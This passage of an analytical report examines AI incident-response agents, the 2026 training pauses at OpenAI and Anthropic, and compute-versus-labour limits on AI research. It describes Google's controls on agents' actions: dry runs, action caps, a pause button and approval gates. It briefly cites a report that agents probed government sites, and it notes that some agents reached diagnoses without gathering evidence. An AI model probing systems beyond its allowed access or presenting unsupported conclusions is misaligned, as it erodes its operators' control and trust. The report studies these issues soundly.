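Small gaps between methods mean little, because results depend heavily on which faults the program happens to pick. On one of the shops, ReAct scored 20.1, 17.0 and 7.3 under three fault schedules.

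### Diagnosing one fault at a time

Agents do much better when they face a single fault and a clear instruction to resolve it. On SREGym, a 2026 benchmark that sets such tasks on live systems, Tian and colleagues report best results of 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for mitigation (restoring the service).

Even at that rate, a laboratory would still need people on call. If a team has four incidents a day and an agent has a 78.5% chance of mitigating each, the agent will mitigate all four on only 38% of days, and an engineer would have to step in on the rest.

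A correct diagnosis can also rest on weak evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 754 faults in live systems and let agents investigate the recordings, so every agent could find the same evidence. The best of the eleven models tested named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 78% of cases on one application and 68% on the other. The eleven models averaged 59% and 49%.

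The researchers also listed the facts an agent would need to confirm each diagnosis. GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting all of them in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. In one case, customers' payments fail because a database accepts no changes. To confirm this, an agent has to look up which services the payment service depends on, pick the order service and read its logs. An agent that skips these steps may still guess correctly, but an engineer who has to approve the repair can't tell whether the diagnosis was a guess.

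*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang et al., 2026) examined 5,000 diagnosis runs to see where agents go wrong. Unsuccessful agents often moved on to unrelated services, repeated shallow searches or ignored evidence they had already found. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service but didn't check its measurements. It then returned to the original symptom and blamed a service that the fault had affected but that hadn't caused it.

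These mistakes are partly avoidable. Lu and colleagues added checks that made agents support their claims with evidence and verify their conclusions. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the model, agent and benchmark.

### OpenAI's tests on its own research problems

OpenAI-Proof Q&A tested models' debugging on problems that OpenAI staff had faced, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. Failures like these would slow automated research. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI has stopped using the test because a review found that some of the problems were unsolvable under the test conditions. A low score could therefore reflect flawed problems rather than poor debugging ability.

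In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a newer test with GPT-5.6. It uses 41 real bugs from research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. The test also includes six tasks that require the model being tested to rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training environments without hints about what to look for.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fixed 32 of 41 bugs (78.05%). It beat GPT-5.6 Sol but scored below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability in AI self-improvement. If the average bug takes a researcher a day, fixing 32 saves 32 days of work, less the time people spend checking the fixes. The saving is smaller if the nine remaining bugs are the slowest to fix, as they may well be.

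The test covers a large part of the debugging in research, but it doesn't show that a model can run a large cluster. OpenAI expects relatively early progress on these bugs because fixing them requires searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. In a separate test, Astra also became better at speeding up the training of a small model on one GPU, though OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show it can operate training runs at the largest scale.

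### Incident response at Anthropic in 2026

In a March 2026 talk, Palcuie said that Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents. His team was still hiring engineers, which might be unnecessary if a model could do on-call work. But he called Claude superhuman at gathering evidence, because it can query many systems in parallel and doesn't get bored after thousands of lines of logs.

Palcuie gives the example of a colleague who was two or three months into the job and had no on-call training. The colleague pointed Claude Code at the logs of some crashing servers, and it found the line of code where they crashed before Palcuie had read two pages of the logs.

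Claude traced the New Year's Eve errors to fraudulent accounts. Palcuie says he would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug and not called in the team that handles account abuse.

Claude was much worse at deciding what the evidence meant. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times for mistaking a lost cache for a surge in demand. A written note can prevent this mistake, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations. New engineers might believe Claude's diagnosis and add servers while the cache stays broken.

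By May, Claude had traced the fault behind Anthropic's crashing training jobs in about two hours instead of two to three days, which is eight to 12 times as fast assuming eight-hour workdays. Anthropic counts this among its most open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on those tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

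Claude did better with the crashing jobs than with the lost cache, perhaps because it could experiment on the jobs by changing one setting at a time. A graph on which requests and errors rise together can't show which caused the other, and an engineer can't safely break a live service's cache to find out.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 investigations in which researchers had taken a wrong turn, including attempts to find out why a training run kept crashing. Given only the work up to that point, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of cases. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. This suggests that Claude can help engineers who are stuck, but that engineers on the right track should be wary of switching to its plan.

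A later account, Anthropic's *Claude on call*, describes Claude as the first responder when the company's continuous integration (CI) system fails. Claude monitors the team's chat channels and alerts, and uses written rules to help decide whether to page an engineer or leave the problem until morning. For example, a rule might require a page if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes, unless a known release is under way.

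When an incident opens, one agent sends others to search the logs, measurements and recent code changes in parallel, then combines their findings. It posts its first evidence-based analysis after a median of 14 minutes. In the fastest cases, it names the cause in that first analysis, within four minutes.

At 10 p.m., an engineer learned that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that the tests had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag, a switch that enables or disables a piece of code without a new release. It judged that the flag was safe to turn off. A colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. The engineer would previously have expected such a problem to take about an hour.

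The account is useful evidence that Claude saves engineers' time, though it also promotes an Anthropic product. It gives no figure for how often the first analysis is right and says that people sometimes need to redirect Claude. Fourteen minutes would also be too long for the most demanding services, since a service with a 99.99% availability target might have only 17 minutes for an entire outage, as in Google's earlier example.

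### Google's safeguards on agents' actions

Google has measured how much agents speed up its incident response. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a tool that suggests one likely cause and the next steps for checking it. In a randomised comparison, it reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Dashboards that automatically assemble the relevant evidence cut the time by about 44% for the incidents they support. That figure may not apply to other incidents, which could be harder to diagnose.

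Another Google system, Detectr, groups complaints from social media, support requests and forums into possible outages, so it can catch problems that ordinary monitoring misses. Google estimates that Detectr has reduced the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total.

Google's AI Operator also carries out repairs. It investigates an alert, chooses and applies a remedy, and tries again if the alert doesn't clear. If it can't find the cause, it passes the incident and its notes to an engineer. It has handled thousands of incidents, but Google hasn't published its success rate.

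AI Operator can't directly run commands on production systems. It sends each proposed repair to a separate control system, which checks that an incident is open, looks for conflicting actions and does a dry run to predict the effects. Fixed limits also cap how many actions an agent can take. During a major outage, engineers can press a "Red Button" to pause every agent's actions at once.

The control system also checks the current state of the service, because the same repair can be safe at one hour and dangerous at another. Suppose three sites share traffic equally and each runs at 60% of its capacity. Taking one out of service raises the other two to 90%, which they can handle. If all three were at 70%, taking one out would overload the other two, which would need to run at 105%. When the risk looks high, the system withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and sends the repair to an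 engineer for approval.

Google's agents start by proposing repairs for people to approve. An agent can act alone on a specific type of incident only after it has matched expert decisions often enough. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents, and a suggestion to roll back counts as correct only if the agent names the exact program and version.

### Why benchmarks and practice give different results

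Knowledge of the particular system accounts for much of the difference. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared general coding agents with agents built for diagnosis. The general agents did better, but even the best combination, Codex with GPT-5.5, found the right cause in 51.2% of cases on average.

In one failure, the agent blamed a network error counter because it had jumped the most, but on that system the counter was always erratic under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor, whose usage had risen by less but was normally near zero. An engineer who knew the system would have recognised that the processor's rise was the unusual one.

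Huang and colleagues then gave the general agents a way to record lessons from past diagnoses and test them before reusing them. Average accuracy across four models rose from 36.1% to 59.0%.

Anthropic's engineers supply similar knowledge by hand. Palcuie wrote Claude a guide to how a request travels through the servers, and another file explains the company's data tables. The CI team has a 617-line guide to investigating a single class of bug. In SRE-Marathon, most agents start without this background and have little time to acquire it.

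Engineers at Anthropic can also correct Claude during an investigation, so its successes there are partly theirs, whereas a benchmark scores the agent alone. Companies choose which incidents to describe, and the training-job crash is only one case, so it shows what Claude can do but not how often it succeeds.

Agents also have much less time in SRE-Marathon than in many real incidents. Most of its faults would end before Claude posted its first analysis, which typically takes 14 minutes at Anthropic. In a longer incident, a slow agent can still be useful.

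Benchmarks can make agents look better than they are. The applications in SRE-Marathon and Cloud-OpsBench are public, so models may have seen their code during training. A laboratory's systems are much larger and mostly private, and a mistake there affects real users and experiments.

### Preventing repeat incidents

Palcuie finds that Claude can turn chat messages and meeting transcripts into a readable postmortem that is about 80% complete. But Claude tends to identify only one cause, whereas serious incidents usually have several. It also lacks information about the system's history, such as why engineers never tested a backup database.

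If engineers share such drafts without checking them, later investigations may rely on false explanations. Palcuie's team therefore tells Claude to mark anything it is unsure of, and a postmortem isn't official until a person has resolved every mark. Claude won't mark mistakes it is confident about, so someone still has to review the whole document.

Anthropic's CI agent also adds a note after every incident and reads the earlier notes before starting a new investigation. One note describes an engineer's mistake and includes the advice to check the measurements before forming a theory. Written guidance like this can save a lot of time. Huang and colleagues cite Microsoft figures in which attaching the right troubleshooting guide reduced the time to mitigate a fairly serious incident from about 18 hours to 13.

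Agents can also prevent incidents by removing their causes. Claude's 800 fixes to API errors and its reviews of new code are examples. This work suits agents better than emergency repair does, because they have time to test a change and people can review it before it reaches users.

### Repairs that still need a person

Whether an agent should act without approval depends on how often it is right and how much harm a wrong repair does. Suppose an engineer takes ten minutes to approve a repair and would catch every wrong one. If the agent acts alone and is right, the outage ends ten minutes sooner. If a wrong repair adds an hour to the outage, acting alone shortens outages on average only when the agent is right more than 86% of the time (10p > 60(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent is right). If a wrong repair is easy to undo and adds only two minutes, the threshold falls to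 17%.

The rules at Google and Anthropic largely follow this logic:

| Action | Who decides |
| --- | --- |
| Reading logs and measurements | The agent, at both companies |
| Repairing a minor incident at Google | The agent, subject to automatic checks |
| Repairs that involve critical operations at Google | An engineer approves the agent's plan |
| Turning a new CI feature up or down at Anthropic | An agent, during a gradual release |
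| Adding servers to Anthropic's CI system | An engineer, following Claude's instructions |
| Merging a code fix at Anthropic | An engineer reviews and merges it |

The companies differ on what access an agent should have. The Anthropic agent that manages gradual releases uses its engineer's permissions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider this kind of access a severe risk, because one mistaken instruction could bring down services worldwide. Google gives each agent its own identity and grants access only when a task needs it.

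More code will probably make approval harder. Google expects to rely more on feature flags and on patches that agents write during incidents, because rollbacks get riskier as changes pile up. Turning off a flag is quick and easy to reverse, but a new patch can introduce another bug, and an engineer has to read it while the service is down.

Requiring approval for repairs also means that someone must be on call. An agent may find the cause of an incident in four minutes at 3 a.m., but an engineer still has to wake up to approve the repair. The engineer might spend ten minutes on the incident instead of an hour, which frees time for other work, but the laboratory still needs enough people to cover every shift.

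## What deliberate halts to training reveal about lost time

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their model development for weeks, far longer than any outage described so far. They did so for safety and security reasons, but the pauses also give some evidence of what the research loop loses when one part stops and the rest continues.

### What stopped and what continued

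The first halt most resembled an outage. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then went through the jobs one by one. On 7 August, OpenAI also paused only the internal work with its upcoming model Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

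On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra jobs were still on hold at that point. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. According to OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, the 11-day pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) adds that the models' tool use stopped too, but an AI wrote that summary, so the detail is uncertain. Work on less capable models presumably continued.

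Anthropic's delay was longer but narrower, affecting only the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. The company put it off by at least six weeks, from November to January, while other research and development continued. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that, as a further experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving later models.

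OpenAI writes that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. It still released GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that by the 28th a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was far enough along for OpenAI to announce that it was holding the model back. Both models might have been ready sooner without the pauses, but no one can observe that, so estimates of the lost time have to come from modelling.

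### How six weeks become two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how quickly AI could take over AI research. Its model is built around effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a laboratory doubles its training compute and also finds a method that needs half as much, its effective compute quadruples. The model also accounts for better AI speeding up research.

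Lifland (2026) uses this model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

It is so small mainly because research continues during the halt. Anthropic's staff and agents can spend the six weeks finding better algorithms and data, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this stock of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as one reason not to make developers delay training.

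Anthropic does lose the new model's help for a time, because the model arrives later. Two to three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks, so the estimate is roughly what one would expect if the new model made research that much faster than the old one.

The small effect also depends on the delay happening only once and on the laboratory continuing to receive new chips in the meantime. If every later run also started six weeks late, the losses would add up. In the AI Futures model, compute grows by about 180% a year whatever happens to research, according to ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026), so a halt doesn't slow the growth in chips.

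Amodei, by contrast, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both views can be right. Anthropic's next model might reach customers six weeks late, which matters in a close race, even if the company's research is only a few days behind.

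### Why a 14-day wait can cost more

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to simulate Anthropic's other measure, a wait before each new model can help with research. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. During each wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

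A wait a third as long as the pretraining delay causes more than ten times as much lost time, mainly because the wait applies to every new model.

To estimate how much this matters with a simplified calculation, suppose that AI does all the research, research speed is proportional to the capability of the best model in use, and capability doubles every 100 days when there are no waits.

If no new model comes into use for six weeks, research continues at a constant speed. Capability rises to 1.29 times its starting level over that time, instead of compounding to 1.34 times. The laboratory would otherwise have reached 1.29 on day 37, so it is five days behind. Once it starts using the improved models, capability grows as fast as before and the laboratory stays five days behind. Anthropic's delay affects only one pretraining run and leaves open other ways to improve models, so the loss could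 plausibly be even smaller.

If every model has to wait 14 days, the laboratory never catches up. The model doing the research is always about 8.5% less capable than the newest one, so research is 8.5% slower and each doubling takes 109 days instead of 100. The laboratory loses nine days on the next doubling as well, and on the one after that. In general, if capability would grow at a rate k without a wait, a wait of length L reduces the growth rate to the value g that satisfies

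g = k × exp(−gL).

The table shows the delay after four doublings.

| Interruption | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| No new models in use for six weeks, once | 5 days |
| No research at all for six weeks, once | 42 days |
| 14-day wait for every model | 37 days |
| Six-week wait for every model | 104 days |
| 60-day wait for every model | 143 days |

The doubling time and the number of doublings are chosen to match Gould and Bostock's 37 days, so the agreement in that row does not support the calculation. The 60-day row is a partial check, and its result is 17 days above their figure. Repetition alone increases the time lost to a six-week wait about twentyfold, from five days to 104.

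The choice of end point matters too, because a recurring loss keeps growing. Lifland gives separate estimates for two earlier milestones, assuming that the wait applies to every incremental improvement in the models:

| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| AI can automate nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | about 3.5 months |
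| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days |

Even at the earliest milestone, the 14-day wait loses about five times as much time as the pretraining delay, so the later end point accounts for only part of the gap between 37 days and two or three days.

The number of companies that wait probably explains little of it, because the AI Futures model follows the leading company. In reality, the number would matter a lot. If only the leader adopts a 60-day wait and a rival is two months behind, the rival could reach superintelligence about two months after the leader would have without the wait. The wait would then delay superintelligence by about 60 days instead of 126.

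### Objections to the estimates

Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the same group's modelling. If the model overestimates how much improvements in AI speed up research, both sets of waiting-period estimates are too high.

One weakness of the original model is that it dated AI's takeover of coding by the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, as measured by METR. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accept that nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate how fast uplift minus one doubles and extend the trend. If engineers are now twice as fast, for example, three doublings would make them nine times as fast (1 + 1 × 2³). Uplift is closer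 to what matters for research, but the forecast still assumes that the trend continues.

The rival model in *AI Takeoff* changes another assumption, about how quickly AI's research judgement improves. In the AI Futures model, it improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The rival model keeps that rate for judging whether small experiments will work at scale, but lowers it to half a standard deviation for judging whether a better test score reflects a real improvement. AI may learn this second skill slowly because the answer is hard to check. The change moves the forecast automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

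That 20-month shift is much larger than the delays in the tables. The delays may be more reliable than the dates, because each comes from comparing two runs of the same model, and some errors affect both runs equally and so largely cancel out. But if progress depends heavily on judgement and AI is slow to acquire it, each new model speeds up research by less, and waiting for one should delay research less.

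It is also unclear whether Anthropic's delay lasted the full six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that the company may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replies that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably reveal it. That reply addresses the suspicion of deceit, but part of an honest delay can still fall in a natural gap between training runs.

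Another comment points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. This could slow capabilities research more than the delayed run does, and the two-to-three-day estimate covers only the run.

### What the halts imply for outages

A short failure that delays one model should set research back very little. Suppose a pretraining cluster is down for two days while experiments continue elsewhere. If the new model would make research 6% faster, getting it two days late sets research back by about three hours.

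The idle chips are likely to lose the laboratory more time. Anthropic could use the chips reserved for its delayed run on other work, but a broken cluster sits idle. If the cluster held a third of the laboratory's research compute, and research slowed in proportion, the two-day failure would set research back about 16 hours.

Small failures matter more when they delay every generation of models. Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run would have lost nearly three days at a typical 5% loss to interruptions. If each new model reached researchers three days late, superintelligence would arrive about eight days late, based on Gould and Bostock's ratio of 37 to 14. That is longer than the estimated setback from Anthropic's six-week delay, although no single three-day loss would attract much attention. An unreliable process for putting new models into internal use would have the same effect, even if training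 ran perfectly.

Repairs and precautions can also add ongoing overhead. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it expanded around the time of its August pause uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. The reinforcement learning pause lasted two weeks, but this overhead continues for as long as the monitoring does.

A failure that stops all agents and experiments at once delays progress by up to an hour for each hour it lasts. One eight-hour failure a month would therefore lose a laboratory up to four days a year, or about 1%. Only a much larger or more lasting loss would have an effect comparable to the proposals for slowing AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by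 AI research) by about a year. The proposal's illustrative laboratory starts with about 66% of its compute going to capabilities and only 7% idle, including spares, machines that are down and new chips not yet in use.

According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a cap on compute slows research immediately, while a rule that keeps new models out of research has more of its effect in the long term. A cluster failure is like a brief cap, since experiments stop at once. A failure that only keeps the newest model out of use is like a brief application of the rule, and the laboratory may barely notice it.

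### Where the comparison fails

Planned halts probably make lost time look less harmful than it is in an outage. Anthropic delayed a run that hadn't started, so it had no partly finished work to lose and could plan what its staff and chips would do instead. A crash can interrupt a run at any hour, destroying recent work and taking engineers away from other tasks.

During Anthropic's delay, agents can still write code and run experiments. An outage can stop that work too, if a network failure takes down both the model service and the cluster.

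In some ways, though, planned halts set research back more than unplanned failures do. Engineers usually try to restore a failed service quickly, whereas OpenAI left working systems switched off until they met new requirements. Its staff also had to rebuild parts of the research environment, and much of that work would be unnecessary after an ordinary hardware fault.

OpenAI's halt after the Hugging Face incident is a comparison that avoids some of these problems, because it interrupted running jobs with little warning. Some jobs resumed under the new controls, but others needed changes first, and many Astra jobs were still waiting weeks later. A laboratory that recorded only how long code execution was unavailable would have missed most of this delay.

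## Operations compared with compute, ideas and human judgement

The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic showed what a laboratory loses when part of the loop stops. Finding the binding constraint instead requires estimating how much faster the loop would run if a laboratory eased one limit and left the others alone. It could make its machines perfectly reliable, buy more chips, run more agents, or get better at choosing experiments.

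### Why more agents still need more chips

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 GPUs for experiments, and each experiment uses 175 GPU-hours, like Amazon's average run. The laboratory can run about 1,370 experiments a day, which is enough if its agents propose 1,000. If the agents become ten times as productive and propose 10,000 a day, the laboratory won't have the compute to run about 8,600 of them. The added productivity is still useful if the agents can tell which experiments are most worth running.

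Agents can also substitute labour for compute by making experiments more efficient. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to speed the code up. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic warns against treating these results as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how slow the starting code is. *AlphaEvolve*, a Google DeepMind agent, found improvements that cut the training time of real language models by 1%.

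Testing ideas on small models also saves chips, but some improvements work best on large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better pretraining algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. A laboratory that ran only small experiments could miss much of the gain at the frontier.

### Estimates of how far labour can replace compute

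When σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits research, but when σ is above 1, the plentiful input can replace much of the scarcer one.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from how much of each OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the laboratories came to use far more compute per employee. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

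Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments near the size of the largest models, instead of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because the models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

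The data can't show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they accept that it could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate also has a problem, because if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer.

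Other analyses take σ from outside AI laboratories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, models research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is cognitive labour and P is all other inputs. In this model σ is 1, and ten times as much labour gives five times as much research effort with P fixed. The 0.7 is labour's share of research and development spending in American data. The weight may be lower for AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing models. Forethought replies that AI could also take over some work that laboratories now pay for as non-labour costs.

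Epoch AI's GATE model uses a σ of 0.61, where σ describes how well progress on one research task can make up for slow progress on another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adopts that figure, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Models of this kind draw on evidence about machines and workers in the wider economy.

These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The main dispute is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and more data on wages and chip prices wouldn't resolve it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI laboratories how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such a survey would be cheap and would come close to testing the question directly.

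### How laboratories use their chips

Final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The other 90% went to experiments and training that didn't directly produce a released model. Researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one to three differs widely from Epoch's nine to one for the same company and year, although the two may define research compute differently.

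Epoch's split also affects how much compute is lost to failures. If large training runs lose 7% of their time to interruptions and experiments lose 2%, as in Amazon's incomplete records, the laboratory loses about 2.5% of its total compute. The true loss could be higher, because some of the 90% counted as experiments goes to large runs and Amazon couldn't measure most of its incidents.

Agents are using a growing share of compute. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used more than $600 of model inference a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute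 had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show how much agents could have achieved without the extra compute.

### Easing one limit at a time

The production function used earlier can put reliability, labour and compute on one scale. The table shows how much each change would raise research output. As before, labour and compute have equal weight, and the starting point is ten units of labour and one of compute. The calculation assumes that failures waste 5% of compute and 0.5% of labour.

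| σ | Perfect reliability | Twice the labour | Twice the compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.3% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 83% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 41% | 41% |
| 2.58 | 1.4% | 78% | 17% |

Perfect reliability adds at most 5.3%, and doubling the compute adds more in every row. When σ is 0.5, though, perfect reliability adds as much as doubling the labour. In that case, a laboratory that already has plenty of agents might gain more from fixing its cluster than from adding agents.

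The comparison unfairly favours compute, because a laboratory can't double its chips overnight. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. A laboratory whose chips grew at that rate would add 5.3% in about 16 days.

### Ideas and the choice between them

Anthropic doesn't seem to be short of ideas. The company describes an explosion of new ideas, tools and simulations, "far more than we have the capacity to pursue", though it is referring to work outside engineering. But a laboratory can have thousands of proposals with little variety among them. The agents in *Athanor* settled on similar recipes because all four were copies of one model.

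Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The usual measure of this is how many times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Tadepalli collects central estimates from about 0.8 to 4, including 1.2 from Forethought and 1.9 from Epoch AI for language models. If better operations permanently raised research effort by 5%, efficiency would eventually be 4% higher under the lowest estimate and 22% higher under the highest, before any feedback from better models. A 5% increase in effort from new chips would have the same effect, so these estimates don't change how better operations rank against new chips.

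Choosing better ideas could have a much larger effect than improving reliability. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, a laboratory that raised this to one in five would get twice as many improvements from the same chips and agents. Perfect reliability would add about as many improvements as raising the success rate from 10% to 10.5%.

Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. In Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models with weaker ones, two researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production models.

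Models are getting better at choosing the next step within a project. In Anthropic's test on 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour, Mythos Preview scored 64%, up from 51% for Opus 4.5, the company's best model the previous November. Another Claude model judged the choices, with access to how each session ended.

The researcher had gone wrong in every one of these cases, so the test is useful for comparing models with each other but not with people. In the control set of 127 strong choices, models won only about 20% of the time. If there were no ties, a laboratory that always followed the model would choose the better step more than half the time only if its researchers were going wrong at over 68% of such moments (0.64p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.5, where p is that share).

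OpenAI's records suggest that people still set the direction. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Tadepalli's model shows how the remaining human work could limit research. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest, total research can't exceed

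L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where L is human labour, however many agents the laboratory runs. With 80% of tasks automated, the cap is five times what people could do alone if σ is 0, and about 62 times if σ is 0.61. Automating half of the remaining human tasks doubles the lower cap and raises the higher one about sixfold.

A laboratory may be far below that cap. Tadepalli simulated progress with many combinations of plausible inputs, and in 80% of them the efficiency of running agents was a bigger limit on acceleration than the range of tasks they could do. This suggests that compute is more of a constraint than judgement. The model leaves out the compute that experiments use, so it probably understates how much compute matters. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than people at choosing research directions.

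### How much AI speeds up research now

In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased output fourfold. That is probably too high. Anthropic notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and that METR has found developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The writer Todd adds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the poll was informal and tilted towards the heaviest users. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates the true gain in labour productivity at around 1.6-fold. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The trend is probably real even if the level is wrong, because Anthropic's researchers had given a median of two for Opus 4.6 in February.

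If compute stays fixed, making researchers faster speeds up research by a smaller factor. Starting from equal amounts of labour and compute, a fourfold rise in labour raises research output 1.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, and twofold if σ is 1. If the true rise in labour is only 1.6-fold, output rises by about a quarter either way.

From August to October 2026, METR studied progress at Anthropic using internal data and staff interviews. A summary on the website Globaia says that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation.

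This is some evidence that compute wasn't the only limit, because if it had been, extra AI labour would have achieved little. But Anthropic may have started with more chips than its researchers could use well, in which case agents would help a lot at first and less later. Faster growth in the compute available for experiments could also have contributed.

### When operations would matter most

The losses in the table are small because laboratories put so much work into reliability. Without that work, buying more chips could be nearly useless. In the earlier example, a synchronous run on 100,000 chips failed every 18 minutes and took ten minutes to recover, which left 44% of the time for training. Perfect reliability would more than double the run's useful compute. Doubling the number of chips would make the run fail every nine minutes, before it had recovered from the previous failure, so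 it would make almost no progress.

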